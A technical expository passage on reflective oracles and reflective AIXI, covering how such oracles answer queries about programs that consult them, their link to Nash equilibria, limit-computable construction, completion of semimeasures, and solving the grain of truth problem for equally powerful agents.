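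There are about $2^l$ such programs, so AIXI*tl* needs on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps per round. With $t=1{,}000$ and $l=20$, that is 1,000 × 1,048,576, or about a billion. A candidate that predicted a second AIXI*tl* by running it would need about a billion steps but would have to stop after a thousand. Raising the limit to a billion steps doesn't help if both agents get the same increase, because the copy then needs about $10^{15}$. A faster program might still predict the copy well enough in a particular game, but there is no general guarantee that AIXI*tl*'s list contains one.

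The trouble here arises because the two agents are equally powerful, not because they are uncomputable, since both are computable. The same was true of the two simulators in matching pennies, where an agent predicted correctly only if it was one level deeper than its opponent. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that real environments can also contain systems as powerful as the agent, and they call AIXI's inability to represent this a fairly fundamental flaw.

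The defence therefore holds for AIXI as a standard for an agent more powerful than everything around it. Even then, having the right hypothesis does not guarantee good play. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, a companion paper to the simulations of 2005, reports that the tested version of AIXI never learned to defect against a simple, stubborn opponent in the game of chicken, where each agent does best if it defects while the other gives way. Among equally powerful agents, AIXI lacks the right hypothesis. It may still come to predict another AIXI's actions correctly, for example if both defect in every round from some point on, but its convergence theorems do not guarantee this.

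## Reflective oracles and how they answer questions about themselves

A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may consult the same oracle. When any definite answer would be wrong, it may answer at random, much as players in matching pennies reach equilibrium by randomising.

### From logic to Turing machines

The idea first appeared in a forum post about logic, Benya Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014), which proposed a function that takes two statements that cannot both be true. Its value is 0 if the first is true, 1 if the second is true, and any number from 0 to 1 if neither is. The statements may refer to the function itself if they meet a technical condition. An agent could apply the function to "action A is strictly better" and "action B is strictly better" and use the value as its probability of taking B. It would then always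 take a best action, and it could randomise if the two were tied. Fallenstein credited the randomised choices of classical game theory and an earlier principle for probabilistic logic by the computer scientist Paul Christiano as inspirations.

Christiano replied that few people could follow the idea in this form, and suggested using Turing machines instead of logic. He had discussed such a version with Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April. His oracle took a program and estimated its output probabilities. In Fallenstein's next version, the oracle returned only whether a probability was above a given number.

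That version of the oracle always answered "no" about programs that might run forever, as Jessica Taylor (2015) recounts in *Forum Digest*, and this made it awkward to build a form of Solomonoff induction on it. Benya Fallenstein (2015) removed the difficulty in *Multibit reflective oracles* by letting the oracle fill in the missing probability arbitrarily. *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein and Taylor worked, announced the first two formal papers that April. One of them, *Reflective Oracles* by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), connects the oracle to game theory.

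### The definition

The programs in question can flip coins and consult the oracle $O$. Given an input $x$, a program $T$ outputs a single bit or runs forever without any output. A query names a program $T$, an input $x$ and a rational number $p$ between 0 and 1. It asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability above $p$. The oracle replies 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $O(T,x,p)$ stands for the probability that it replies 1. The oracle is reflective if every query meets two conditions:

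$$\Pr[T^O(x)=1]>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=1,$$
$$\Pr[T^O(x)=0]>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=0 .$$

The superscript means that $T$ runs with this same oracle.

If $T$ always halts, the second condition applies exactly when the probability of a 1 is below $p$. The oracle then has a choice only if the probability equals $p$. If $T$ might run forever, there can be a whole range of such values. Take a program with the probabilities of the three-program predictor described earlier, which gave 1/2 to a 0, 1/4 to a 1 and the remaining 1/4 to no outcome:

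| Value of $p$ | Reply to "is the probability of a 1 above $p$?" |
|---|---|
| below 1/4 | 1 |
| from 1/4 to 1/2 | either, possibly at random |
| above 1/2 | 0 |

The definition sets a condition that the oracle's replies must meet, but it doesn't say how to compute them. The output probabilities of $T$ may depend on the oracle's replies, and those replies must be correct about the same probabilities. All the replies must therefore be consistent with one another, and the existence of such an oracle has to be proved.

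Each call to the oracle is an independent random event, even if a program repeats a query. If a repeated query always got the same reply, agent 2 in matching pennies could make the query that agent 1 uses to choose heads or tails, learn its choice and win every time.

### A program that does the opposite

Let $T$ be a program that asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the reply. (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own source code, so this query is legitimate.) Write $a$ for the probability that the oracle replies 1. Then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-a$, and there are three cases:

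- If $a$ is below 1/2, $T$ outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always reply 1, so $a$ would have to be 1.
- If $a$ is above 1/2, $T$ outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always reply 0, so $a$ would have to be 0.
- If $a$ is exactly 1/2, $T$ outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may reply at random.

Only the last case is consistent. As Leike and colleagues point out, every reflective oracle must therefore reply 1 to this query with probability exactly 1/2. Its replies about $T$ are still definite at other thresholds. For example, it must reply 1 at a threshold of 0.49 and 0 at 0.51.

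Variations on the program also fail to contradict the oracle. A program that asks about a threshold of 0.9 and outputs the opposite of the reply forces the oracle to reply 1 with probability 0.1, so the program outputs 1 exactly 90 per cent of the time. If a program asks the original question three times and outputs the opposite of the majority, the oracle can still consistently reply 1 with probability 1/2, because three independent replies are then equally likely to have a majority of 1s or of 0s.

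A program that outputs the oracle's reply unchanged causes no contradiction. If the oracle always replies 1, the program always outputs 1 and the reply is correct. Always replying 0 also works, as does replying 1 exactly half the time, so there is more than one reflective oracle.

### Choosing an action with one query

An agent in a one-round game needs to know which of its actions has the higher expected reward. It can't find out by running a program that describes the world, because the world may contain another agent trying to do the same. Fallenstein and colleagues let it ask the oracle instead.

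For actions 0 and 1, they define a program $E$ that simulates the world once with the agent's action set to 1 and once with it set to 0. Call the resulting rewards $u_1$ and $u_0$. The program then outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}.$$

Averaged over everything random in the world, the probability that $E$ outputs 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected reward. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and uses the reply as its action. If one action is better, the oracle must return it. If the two are tied, either reply is optimal.

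In the paper's example, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. If $20 counts as a reward of 1, $15 counts as 0.75, and $E$ outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The oracle must return 0, so the agent takes the $20. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on.

The agent makes one oracle call and stops, without ever running $E$, so a simulation of a world containing such agents does not hang when it runs them.

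### Uneven matching pennies

In ordinary matching pennies both agents choose evenly, so it might seem that the oracle merely flips a fair coin whenever it is in difficulty. An uneven version shows that consistency can require other probabilities. Agent 1 now gets only 1/2 for matching on tails:

| Uneven matching pennies | Agent 2: heads | Agent 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
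| **Agent 1: tails** | 0, 1 | 1/2, 0 |

Both agents choose by the method above, with heads as action 1. Let $x$ be the probability that agent 1 shows heads and $y$ the probability that agent 2 does.

Agent 1 expects $y$ from heads and $(1-y)/2$ from tails. Its program $E_1$ therefore outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{y-\tfrac{1-y}{2}+1}{2}=\frac14+\frac{3y}{4},$$

which is above 1/2 when $y$ is above 1/3. Agent 2 expects $1-x$ from heads and $x$ from tails, so its program $E_2$ outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. This is above 1/2 when $x$ is below 1/2.

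But $x$ and $y$ are themselves the probabilities that the oracle replies 1 to the two agents' queries. If $y$ were above 1/3, agent 1 would always show heads, so $x$ would be 1. Agent 2 would then always show tails, so $y$ would be 0, a contradiction. If $y$ were below 1/3, agent 1 would always show tails and agent 2 would always show heads, so $y$ would be 1, which is also a contradiction. So $y$ must be 1/3, which means the oracle's reply to agent 2 is random. The oracle can only reply randomly if $E_2$ outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and this requires $x=1/2$.

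Agent 1 thus shows heads half the time and agent 2 a third of the time. On average, agent 1 gets 1/3 and agent 2 gets 1/2 whichever side it shows, so neither can gain by changing. All the randomness in their choices comes from the oracle, and neither agent calculates the number 1/3.

Agent 2's probabilities depend on agent 1's rewards rather than its own, because agent 2 has to keep agent 1 indifferent between heads and tails. If agent 1's reward for a match on tails were only 1/4, agent 2 would show heads a fifth of the time, and agent 1 would still choose heads or tails with equal probability.

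### Reflective oracles and Nash equilibria

The same argument works for any one-round game between finitely many agents. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies the reflective conditions on the queries they make. Nash equilibrium and the reflective conditions both require that an agent take an action with positive probability only if no other action would do better.

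Every reflective oracle therefore makes such agents play some equilibrium. Conversely, every equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle, because one can fix the replies to the agents' queries at the equilibrium probabilities and still find consistent replies to all other queries. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle's replies determine which one the agents play. Fallenstein more accurately describes the correspondence from oracles to equilibria as many-to-one, while Taylor calls it one-to-one. Many oracles can produce the same equilibrium because they can differ in their replies to the endless queries that have nothing to do with the game.

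In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs divided by 5 and defection as action 1, $E$ outputs 1 with probability 0.7 if the other agent cooperates and 0.6 if it defects. Both probabilities are above 1/2, so the oracle must answer 1 and both agents defect. Fallenstein confirmed this when a reader asked, and added that it was not meant as a desirable feature.

The paper presents the theorem as a foundation for game theory. Classical game theory begins with a list of the players and treats them as special objects. In the paper, the other agents are parts of the program that describes the world, and an equilibrium results when each agent maximises its expected reward. But these agents already have an accurate description of the world, including each other's programs, so the theorem doesn't explain how agents could learn to play an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues note that the paper covered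 only one-round games and did not address the grain of truth problem.

A game's equilibrium can also provide a reflective oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues turn a suitable finite set of queries into a game with one main agent for each query. The agent's payoff for action 0 is $p$, and its expected payoff for action 1 is the probability that the query's program outputs 1. In equilibrium, the agent takes action 1 if that probability is above $p$ and action 0 if it is below, which matches the answers a reflective oracle must give.

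A program may call the oracle several times, and each call needs an independent reply. The game therefore adds copies of each main agent, and opponents that play a version of matching pennies against the copies. These added games force every copy to randomise with the same probabilities as the original. If there are $n$ queries and no program makes more than $B$ calls, the game needs $n(2B+1)$ agents.

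The program that does the opposite needs only three. The main agent gets 1/2 for action 0. For action 1, it gets 1 if its copy takes action 0 and nothing otherwise. If both take action 1 with probability $a$, the main agent's expected payoff from action 1 is $1-a$, and the only equilibrium is again $a=1/2$. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can find the oracle's replies for a finite set of this kind.

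### Why a reflective oracle exists

The full definition covers infinitely many queries, including many about programs that never halt. The existence proof gives a way to correct any guess about all the replies, then shows that some guess needs no correction.

For the program that does the opposite, the guess is a single number $a$. If $a$ is below 1/2, the corrected value is 1, and if it is above 1/2, the corrected value is 0. At $a=1/2$ the oracle may reply with any probability, so every number from 0 to 1 is an allowed correction, including 1/2 itself. If the rule allowed only 0 or only 1 there, no guess would be its own correction.

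Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to correction rules of this kind, which may allow more than one correction for a guess. It guarantees that some guess is among its own allowed corrections if three conditions hold. First, the possible guesses must form a set that is convex (it contains every weighted average of two of its members) and compact (here, roughly, closed and bounded). Second, the allowed corrections of each guess must form a non-empty convex set. Third, if a sequence of guesses and a matching sequence of their allowed corrections both converge, the limit of the corrections must be an allowed correction of the limiting guess. Economists use the same theorem to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

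For the full oracle, a guess has two infinite lists, so the proof needs the infinite-dimensional version of the theorem. One list gives the probability of replying 1 to each query. The other gives every program $M$ a provisional probability $e(M)$ of outputting 1. Fallenstein and colleagues treat each intermediate state of a program as a program in its own right, which lets them correct the second list by looking one step ahead:

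- If $M$ takes an ordinary step, its corrected value is the value of the state it reaches.
- If $M$ flips a coin, its corrected value is the average over the two resulting states, weighted by their probabilities.
- If $M$ calls the oracle, its corrected value is also an average over the two resulting states, weighted by the guessed reply probabilities.
- If $M$ halts, its corrected value is its output, 0 or 1.

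The corrected reply to a query about $M$ is 1 if $e(M)$ is above $p$, 0 if it is below, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal. Each of these sets of replies is convex, since it is either a single number or the whole interval. The sets also satisfy the condition on limits. If the values of $e(M)$ converge to a number above $p$, they are eventually all above $p$, so the corrected replies are eventually all 1 and their limit is 1.

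At a fixed point, $e(M)$ is at least the probability that $M$ outputs 1 and at most the probability that it does not output 0. For a program that always halts, these bounds are equal, so $e(M)$ is exactly the probability that $M$ outputs 1. For a program that returns to the same state forever, the only constraint is $e(M)=e(M)$, which any number satisfies, so the oracle can assign any probability to the program outputting 1.

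### Finding an oracle by search

Kakutani's theorem gives no procedure for finding the fixed point. Wyeth and colleagues write that the resulting probabilities at first seemed like they might lie beyond every level of the usual computability hierarchy. However, Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable.

One way to construct a reflective oracle is to put all queries in a numbered list and search through partial oracles. At level $k$, a partial oracle covers only the first $k$ queries and gives each a reply probability that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$, so each level has finitely many partial oracles. Level 1 has three, because its single query can take the values 0, 1/2 and 1. Level 2 has two queries with five possible values each, which makes $5^2 = 25$ partial oracles, and level 3 has $9^3 = 729$.

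To test a partial oracle, the procedure simulates the programs in its queries for up to $k$ steps. When a program makes a query whose recorded value is $v$, the simulation continues with reply 1 with probability $v-2^{-k-1}$ and with reply 0 with probability $1-v-2^{-k-1}$. With the remaining probability $2^{-k}$, it stops without an output. It also stops without an output if the program runs out of steps or makes a query that the partial oracle does not yet cover. Stopping this way can only lower the probability of each output, so the simulation gives lower bounds on the true output probabilities. The partial oracle fails the test if these bounds show that one of its values violates the reflective conditions.

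The search extends a partial oracle that passes to one at the next level that also passes. The extension covers one more query and may change each old value by at most one step of the finer grid. If no extension passes, the search backtracks and tries another branch.

The program that does the opposite shows how far the search may have to go back. Suppose its query is first in the list, the program needs ten steps to finish, and the search begins with the value 1. Up to level 9, the simulation always gives up before the program outputs anything, so no test rules this value out. At level 10 the grid has steps of 1/1024, and the bounds are

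$$1-v-\tfrac{1}{2048}\ \text{ for output 1},\qquad v-\tfrac{1}{2048}\ \text{ for output 0}.$$

If $v$ is even one step above 1/2, the bound for output 0 is above 1/2, so the reply would have to be 0. One step below 1/2, the reply would have to be 1. Only 1/2 itself passes. But the search started at 1, and its value could fall by at most

$$\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots+\tfrac1{1024}=\tfrac12-\tfrac1{1024}$$

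on the way to level 10. It has reached at best one step above 1/2. Every branch from the starting value 1 therefore fails, and the search has to go back to level 1 and begin with another value.

Each level has finitely many partial oracles, so the search can revise its choice at that level only finitely many times. It never runs out of candidates, because rounding the values of a true reflective oracle to each grid gives a branch that passes every test. The choice at each level therefore eventually stops changing, and the reply probabilities converge. The limit is reflective because the tests would detect any violation of the conditions at some finite level. Nobody can tell at any stage whether the search will have to backtrack again, so the oracle is limit-computable but not computable.

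The argument that the search never runs out requires that a reflective oracle exists, which the fixed-point theorem proves. The search therefore adds a procedure to the earlier proof but does not replace it. It also shows that a reflective oracle can be limit-computable, as an ε-optimal AIXI with recursive value is.

### Why the oracle does not decide halting

A reflective oracle gives definite answers about programs, but those answers need not reveal which programs halt. To test whether a program $h$ halts, one could ask the oracle about a second program that runs $h$ and then outputs 1. If $h$ halts, the oracle must reply 1 at any threshold below 1. But if $h$ runs forever, the second program outputs nothing, and the oracle may still reply 1.

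Leike and colleagues prove that no cleverer method works with every reflective oracle. If one did, it would work with the limit-computable oracle from the search. A program could then ask whether the search will ever change a given reply probability by more than a small amount, because this is a question about whether another program halts. By repeating the question as the search runs, until the answer is no, the program could calculate any reply probability to within 1/3.

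Suppose a program could calculate, with an error of at most 1/3, the probability that the oracle replies 1 to the query "do I output 1 with probability above 1/2?". The program outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Nothing in the program is random, so the oracle must reply 0 or 1 with certainty. An error of 1/3 is too small to confuse the two, so the program always outputs the opposite of the oracle's reply. This is a contradiction, so no such program can exist. The original program that does the opposite causes no contradiction because it can only draw a random reply and cannot calculate the reply's probability.

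The theorem still allows some reflective oracles to reveal this information. Under the definition, an oracle can treat every ordinary program (one that never consults the oracle) as if it output 0 whenever it really outputs nothing. Such an oracle replies 0 to the query about $h$ at threshold 1/2 exactly when $h$ runs forever, so it decides halting for ordinary programs. By the argument above, it is not limit-computable. As explained earlier, no oracle can reliably decide halting for the programs that consult it.

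### Completion

A semimeasure loses probability to programs that never produce an output. The oracle can't identify these programs in general, but it can assign the lost probability to the possible outputs. This gives a full probability distribution, called the completion of the semimeasure.

The earlier program outputs 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the oracle replies 1 to every query about it with a threshold below 0.3 and 0 to every query with a threshold above 0.3. Binary search finds this crossing point:

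| Threshold | Reply | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3/8 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5/16 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 9/32 | 1 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |
| 19/64 | 1 | 0.296875 to 0.3125 |

Each query halves the interval, so a program with access to the oracle can find the completed probability to any precision. Here the completion gives output 1 a probability of 0.3 and output 0 a probability of 0.7. The oracle has added 0.05 to the first and 0.2 to the second. It could have divided the missing 1/4 in any other way, but completion never lowers the probability of an output.

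The same search can also produce outputs at random, using a method that Fallenstein and colleagues describe in their work on reflective AIXI. The program flips a fair coin before each step of the search. On heads, it returns the oracle's reply at the current threshold and stops; on tails, it moves to the next threshold. The replies above are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which are the first binary digits of 0.3, and the program returns the $n$th digit with probability $2^{-n}$. Its probability of returning 1 is therefore 1/4 + 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 0.3. The new program halts with probability 1 even if the original often runs forever.

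In Leike and colleagues' version, the oracle may reply at random for every threshold between 1/4 and 1/2, so the search may end at a different point each time. The completed probability is the average of these end points. If the oracle gives each answer with equal probability throughout that range, the end points are spread evenly over it and their average is 3/8. Wyeth and colleagues apply a stricter rule, which requires a single crossing point, and call an oracle that follows it a "step" reflective oracle.

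The oracle's completion depends on the program itself as well as its output probabilities. For example, two programs that both run forever have the same semimeasure, which assigns probability 0 to every output. But the oracle may complete one so that it outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other so that it always outputs 1.

### More than two symbols

All the programs so far output a single bit, but agents may have many actions and percepts. Leike and colleagues encoded percepts as strings of bits and limited agents to two actions. Wyeth and colleagues extended the oracle to larger alphabets, which removes the need for such encodings.

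Applying the old definition to each symbol separately can give probabilities that sum to more than 1. For example, a program for rock, paper, scissors might output each move with probability 0.2 and run forever with probability 0.4. An oracle that handled each move separately could assign all of the missing 0.4 to each one. Each move would then have probability 0.6, for a total of 1.8.

Wyeth and colleagues therefore require a single set of crossing points $q_\alpha$, one for each symbol $\alpha$, that add up to 1. Each $q_\alpha$ must be at least the probability that the program outputs $\alpha$. The oracle replies 1 to a query about $\alpha$ if the threshold is below $q_\alpha$ and 0 if it is above. In the example, the crossing points could be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, or 1/3 each. Wyeth and colleagues prove that reflective oracles of this kind exist and that some of them are limit-computable.

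The symbols also have types, because the history contains both actions and percepts but an agent's next output has to be an action. To complete a policy, the oracle distributes the missing probability over actions only, and to complete an environment, over percepts only. A program that outputs a symbol of the wrong type counts as having output nothing. With types, one oracle can complete any program into a proper policy or a proper environment, including programs that consult the oracle about other agents.

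## Building an AIXI whose hypotheses include its equals

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use it, so an agent with such an oracle can consider worlds in which other agents have the same oracle. Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI with this oracle. It assigns a weight to every environment that a program with the oracle can generate, and maximises expected reward under the resulting mixture. Two such agents can have correct hypotheses about each other only if a program with the oracle can also carry out this policy, and most of the work is in proving that one can.

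### Environments and policies from one list of programs

The construction starts with one fixed reflective oracle $O$ and a list of all programs that can flip coins and consult it. Each program reads a history and outputs the next symbol, which may be a percept or an action. Using the oracle to complete every program over percepts gives the class of reflective environments, which Leike and colleagues write as $\mathcal M^O_{\text{refl}}$. Completing the programs over actions gives the class of reflective policies, $\mathcal P^O_{\text{refl}}$, which Wyeth and colleagues added.

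A prior needs such a list because it has to give each hypothesis a weight. Without the oracle, no program could list exactly the environments that never lose probability, because that would require determining which programs always produce a percept. Completion avoids this problem by turning every program in the list into a full environment. It leaves unchanged any program that already was one, so the list still includes all of them.

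Suppose that agents A and B play a game and both have reflective policies. A's subjective environment combines the game with B's policy, and its probabilities average over everything that A does not see. For example, consider a faulty version of matching pennies in which A should win when the coins match, but the game pays the wrong agent in one round out of five. A sees only its own coin and reward. B picks heads or tails with equal probability in round one and shows the same side in every later round. In round one, A shows heads and receives 1. If A shows heads again, how likely is it to receive another 1?

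Write $p$ and $q$ for the probabilities that A's policy gave to heads in the two rounds. The history up to A's second choice has probability

$$pq\cdot\tfrac12\,(0.8+0.2)=0.5\,pq ,$$

where the two terms cover the cases in which B's coin is heads and tails. The same history followed by another 1 has probability

$$pq\cdot\tfrac12\,(0.8^2+0.2^2)=0.34\,pq .$$

The answer is the ratio, 0.68. Since $p$ and $q$ cancel, A's subjective environment does not depend on A's own policy, as the definition of an environment requires. Wyeth and colleagues prove that this cancellation happens in every game.

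They also show how to turn programs for the game and for the other agents' policies into a program for the subjective environment. This program finds B's action probabilities by querying the oracle, using the binary search described earlier, and then does sums and divisions like those above. It never runs B's program, which avoids an endless regress of mutual simulation. Since the result is a program with access to $O$, A's subjective environment is in the class of reflective environments. A therefore needs no special kind of hypothesis for other agents and doesn't need to know at the start that there are any.

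### Drawing a hypothesis and testing it

The agent predicts with a mixture of all its hypotheses, and its policy depends on that mixture. If no program with access to $O$ could produce the mixture, there would be no reason to expect the policy to be in the class either.

Fallenstein and colleagues built the mixture in 2015 by rejection sampling. To predict the next bit after a history $x$, their program draws a hypothesis from the prior, calculates the probability the hypothesis assigns to $x$, and accepts the hypothesis with that probability. If it accepts, it outputs a next bit drawn from the hypothesis. Otherwise it draws a new hypothesis and repeats the process.

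This procedure applies Bayes' rule without dividing, because the chance of drawing and accepting a hypothesis is its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data. Suppose the two hypotheses are a biased coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and a fair coin, each with weight ½. After two heads, a single draw selects and accepts the biased coin with probability ½ × 0.81 = 0.405 and the fair coin with probability ½ × 0.25 = 0.125. The biased coin's posterior probability is its share of the total, 0.405/0.53, or 76 per cent. The program predicts a third head with probability 0.81 and needs about two draws on average to accept a hypothesis.

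This predictor works even in an environment designed to make it fail. Fallenstein and colleagues describe an environment that always outputs the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. A program with access to $O$ can implement this environment, so the environment is among the predictor's hypotheses, and the predictor converges to correct predictions in all such environments. The only consistent solution here is for each bit to have probability 1/2.

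Rejection sampling has to draw hypotheses with the right probabilities. A program can do this if the weights add up to 1 and it can approximate them to any precision. Solomonoff's weights, $2^{-K(\nu)}$, add up to less than 1 and are only lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate them from below but can't tell how close it is. (If they added up to exactly 1, a program could also bound each weight from above by subtracting its lower bounds on all the others from 1.) A program can still draw from such weights, but with some probability the draw never finishes.

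This risk recurs with every new draw. Let the weights add up to $s$, and let $Z$ be the weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the history. Each draw leads to an output with probability $Z$, hangs with probability $1-s$, and otherwise leads to another draw. The program therefore produces an output with probability

$$\frac{Z}{Z+1-s} .$$

As the history grows, $Z$ usually shrinks. If $s$ is 0.9 and $Z$ has fallen to one in a million, the program outputs something only about once in 100,000 runs, so almost the entire prediction would come from the oracle's completion, whatever the evidence. Wyeth and colleagues note that the 2015 proof does not extend to weights like Solomonoff's.

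### A mixture that divides by its own completion

Calculating the mixture directly runs into a different problem. Write $m(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ for the weighted sum over all hypotheses. With the oracle's help, a program can approximate $m(x)$ from below. But the predicted probability of a symbol $a$ is the ratio $m(xa)/m(x)$, and an estimate of the denominator that is too low makes the ratio too high. If the estimates so far are 0.10 and 0.20, the ratio is 0.5. If the denominator later turns out to be 0.40 and the numerator stays the same, the ratio drops to 0.25. A program that outputs symbols at random can add to a symbol's probability as it keeps computing, but it cannot take back a symbol it has already output. It is therefore unclear whether any program outputs symbols with these probabilities, and the oracle can only complete programs.

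The solution of Wyeth and colleagues is to divide by a quantity that the program can find to any precision. Their program $Q$ has access to its own source code. Let $\zeta$ be the completion of $Q$. After the history $x$, $Q$ outputs $a$ with probability

$$\lambda_Q(a\mid x)=\frac{m(xa)}{\zeta(x)} .$$

$Q$ approximates the numerator from below and finds the denominator by querying the oracle about $Q$. This is not circular, because $\zeta(x)$ depends only on how the oracle completed $Q$ on shorter histories, starting from the empty history, whose probability is 1. $Q$ also never runs itself. The denominator is never zero, since some hypothesis gives positive probability to every finite sequence.

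Completion never lowers the probability of an output, so $\zeta(a\mid x)\ge\lambda_Q(a\mid x)$. Dominance follows in one line:

$$\zeta(xa)=\zeta(x)\,\zeta(a\mid x)\;\ge\;\zeta(x)\,\frac{m(xa)}{\zeta(x)}=m(xa)\;\ge\;w_\nu\,\nu(xa).$$

The same inequality ensures that the output probabilities of $Q$ never add up to more than 1, because the values of $m(xa)$ for all symbols $a$ add up to $m(x)$, which is at most $\zeta(x)$.

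To see the effect of the missing weight, suppose that each of the two coins has a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, and that the oracle always divides lost probability equally between heads and tails.

| History $x$ | $\zeta(x)$ | $Q$ outputs heads / tails / nothing | Completed: heads / tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0.56 / 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.66 / 0.34 |
| heads | 0.66 | 0.642 / 0.206 / 0.152 | 0.718 / 0.282 |

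Two heads in a row have probability 0.66 × 0.718 = 0.474 under $\zeta$, which is more than the 0.424 under $m$. Ordinary Bayesian updating would give the second head a probability of 0.424/0.56 = 0.757, but $\zeta$ gives it 0.718. So $\zeta$ is not the Bayesian mixture with its weights scaled up to 1. The convergence theorems don't need it to be, because they rely only on dominance. If the weights already add up to 1, $Q$ loses no probability and $\zeta$ is the ordinary mixture.

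For the class of policies, the construction gives a mixture policy $\zeta$ that an agent can use as its belief about an unknown opponent. For the class of environments, it gives a mixture that Leike and colleagues write as $\bar\xi$, which replaces AIXI's $\xi$. AIXI's $\xi$ also belonged to its own hypothesis class, but as a semimeasure, and AIXI's policy was still outside the class. Unlike $\xi$, $\bar\xi$ loses no probability, and the oracle can answer questions about it.

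### Comparing actions whose values may be equal

Reflective AIXI is a Bayes-optimal policy for $\bar\xi$. A program with the oracle can approximate the values of its actions as closely as it likes, because it can find the percept probabilities to any precision and later rewards count for less and less. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, all rewards after the next 44 rounds together contribute at most $0.9^{44}$, or 0.0097, to the value. Planning 44 rounds ahead thus gives the value to within 0.01. With two actions and two percepts this means $4^{44}$ possible futures, about $3\times10^{26}$, which is a finite number. (The proof assumes that the remaining discount $\Gamma_t$ is computable, so that the program knows how far ahead it has to plan.)

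Choosing between actions is harder, because their values may be equal and no finite precision can confirm that they are. The method for one-round games carries over if values take the place of rewards. Let $V^*(h\alpha)$ be the value of taking action $\alpha$ after the history $h$ and acting optimally from then on. A program $T$ outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V^*(h\alpha)-V^*(h\beta)+1}{2},$$

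and the agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, taking $\alpha$ if the reply is 1 and $\beta$ if it is 0. As before, the reply must favour the better action and can be random only if the two values are equal.

$T$ can match the required probability without calculating it exactly. It generates a random number between 0 and 1 digit by digit, compares it with better and better estimates of the target, and stops as soon as it is clear which is larger. With probability 1, it stops after finitely many digits.

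Reflective AIXI's policy is exactly optimal, and its action probabilities are limit-computable if $O$ is. For ordinary AIXI, Leike and Hutter avoided the problem of ties by accepting a loss of up to ε in value, which made the policy limit-computable.

### Why the agent has to randomise

Every environment also has an optimal policy that never randomises, for example one that always chooses $\alpha$ in a tie. But Leike and colleagues point out that such policies are typically not computable with the oracle. A program that followed this rule would have to recognise ties, which the oracle does not reveal.

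The proof that AIXI's policy is not computable extends to reflective AIXI, where it shows that any Bayes-optimal policy for $\bar\xi$ in the class must sometimes randomise. Suppose one such policy never did. The oracle would then have to give definite answers about the policy's next action, so a program with access to $O$ could implement the environment from the earlier proof, which rewards the agent only once it departs from the policy. The same contradiction follows.

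This argument doesn't apply to a policy that randomises, because no program can predict its next action with certainty. The environment can only sample independently from the policy's action probabilities. If the policy chooses evenly between two actions, that sample will differ from the agent's actual choice half the time. The argument therefore rules out only a deterministic policy for reflective AIXI, whereas it ruled out any computable policy for ordinary AIXI.

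### The class contains its own best responses

Let A and B be reflective AIXIs that use the same oracle. B's policy is reflective, so A's subjective environment is in A's hypothesis class and has positive weight, and the same is true for B. Leike and colleagues state the general result that, for every lower semicomputable prior over the class, a program with the oracle can compute a Bayes-optimal policy. The agents may have different priors and discount functions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a later work on agents that predict their own actions, describes this as a solution to the general grain of truth problem for decoupled Bayesian agents, which model the environment as separate from their own policy.

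Adding tit-for-tat to the small class for the prisoner's dilemma created a best response outside that class. The class of reflective policies already contains tit-for-tat, along with an optimal reply to any mixture of its members that a program with the oracle can produce.

A's total error in predicting B is now bounded. If A's subjective environment has weight $2^{-1000}$, A's expected total squared error is at most 1,000 × 0.3466, or about 347, even if they play matching pennies forever. The errors of the two deterministic agents considered earlier grew without limit. Reflective agents can randomise, and giving heads a probability of 1/2 has zero error if the other agent chooses heads and tails with equal probability.

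For Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, where the agents know the game, Wyeth and colleagues give each agent the mixture policy $\zeta$ as its belief about every opponent. Combining $\zeta$ with the game produces an environment that a program with the oracle can compute, so some best response to it is a reflective policy. Since $\zeta$ dominates all reflective policies, each agent's beliefs allow for the policies the others use.

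### How large the class is

For any choice of reflective oracle, the class contains every computable environment. It also contains the mixture $\bar\xi$, which is not computable. An argument about predicting bits shows why such a mixture cannot be. If it were computable, a program could generate a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the mixture gives a probability of at most 0.6. The mixture's probability for the first $n$ bits would then be at most $0.6^n$, which eventually falls below any fixed positive number. But the sequence is computable, so some hypothesis gives it probability 1, and by dominance the mixture's probability never falls below that hypothesis's weight.

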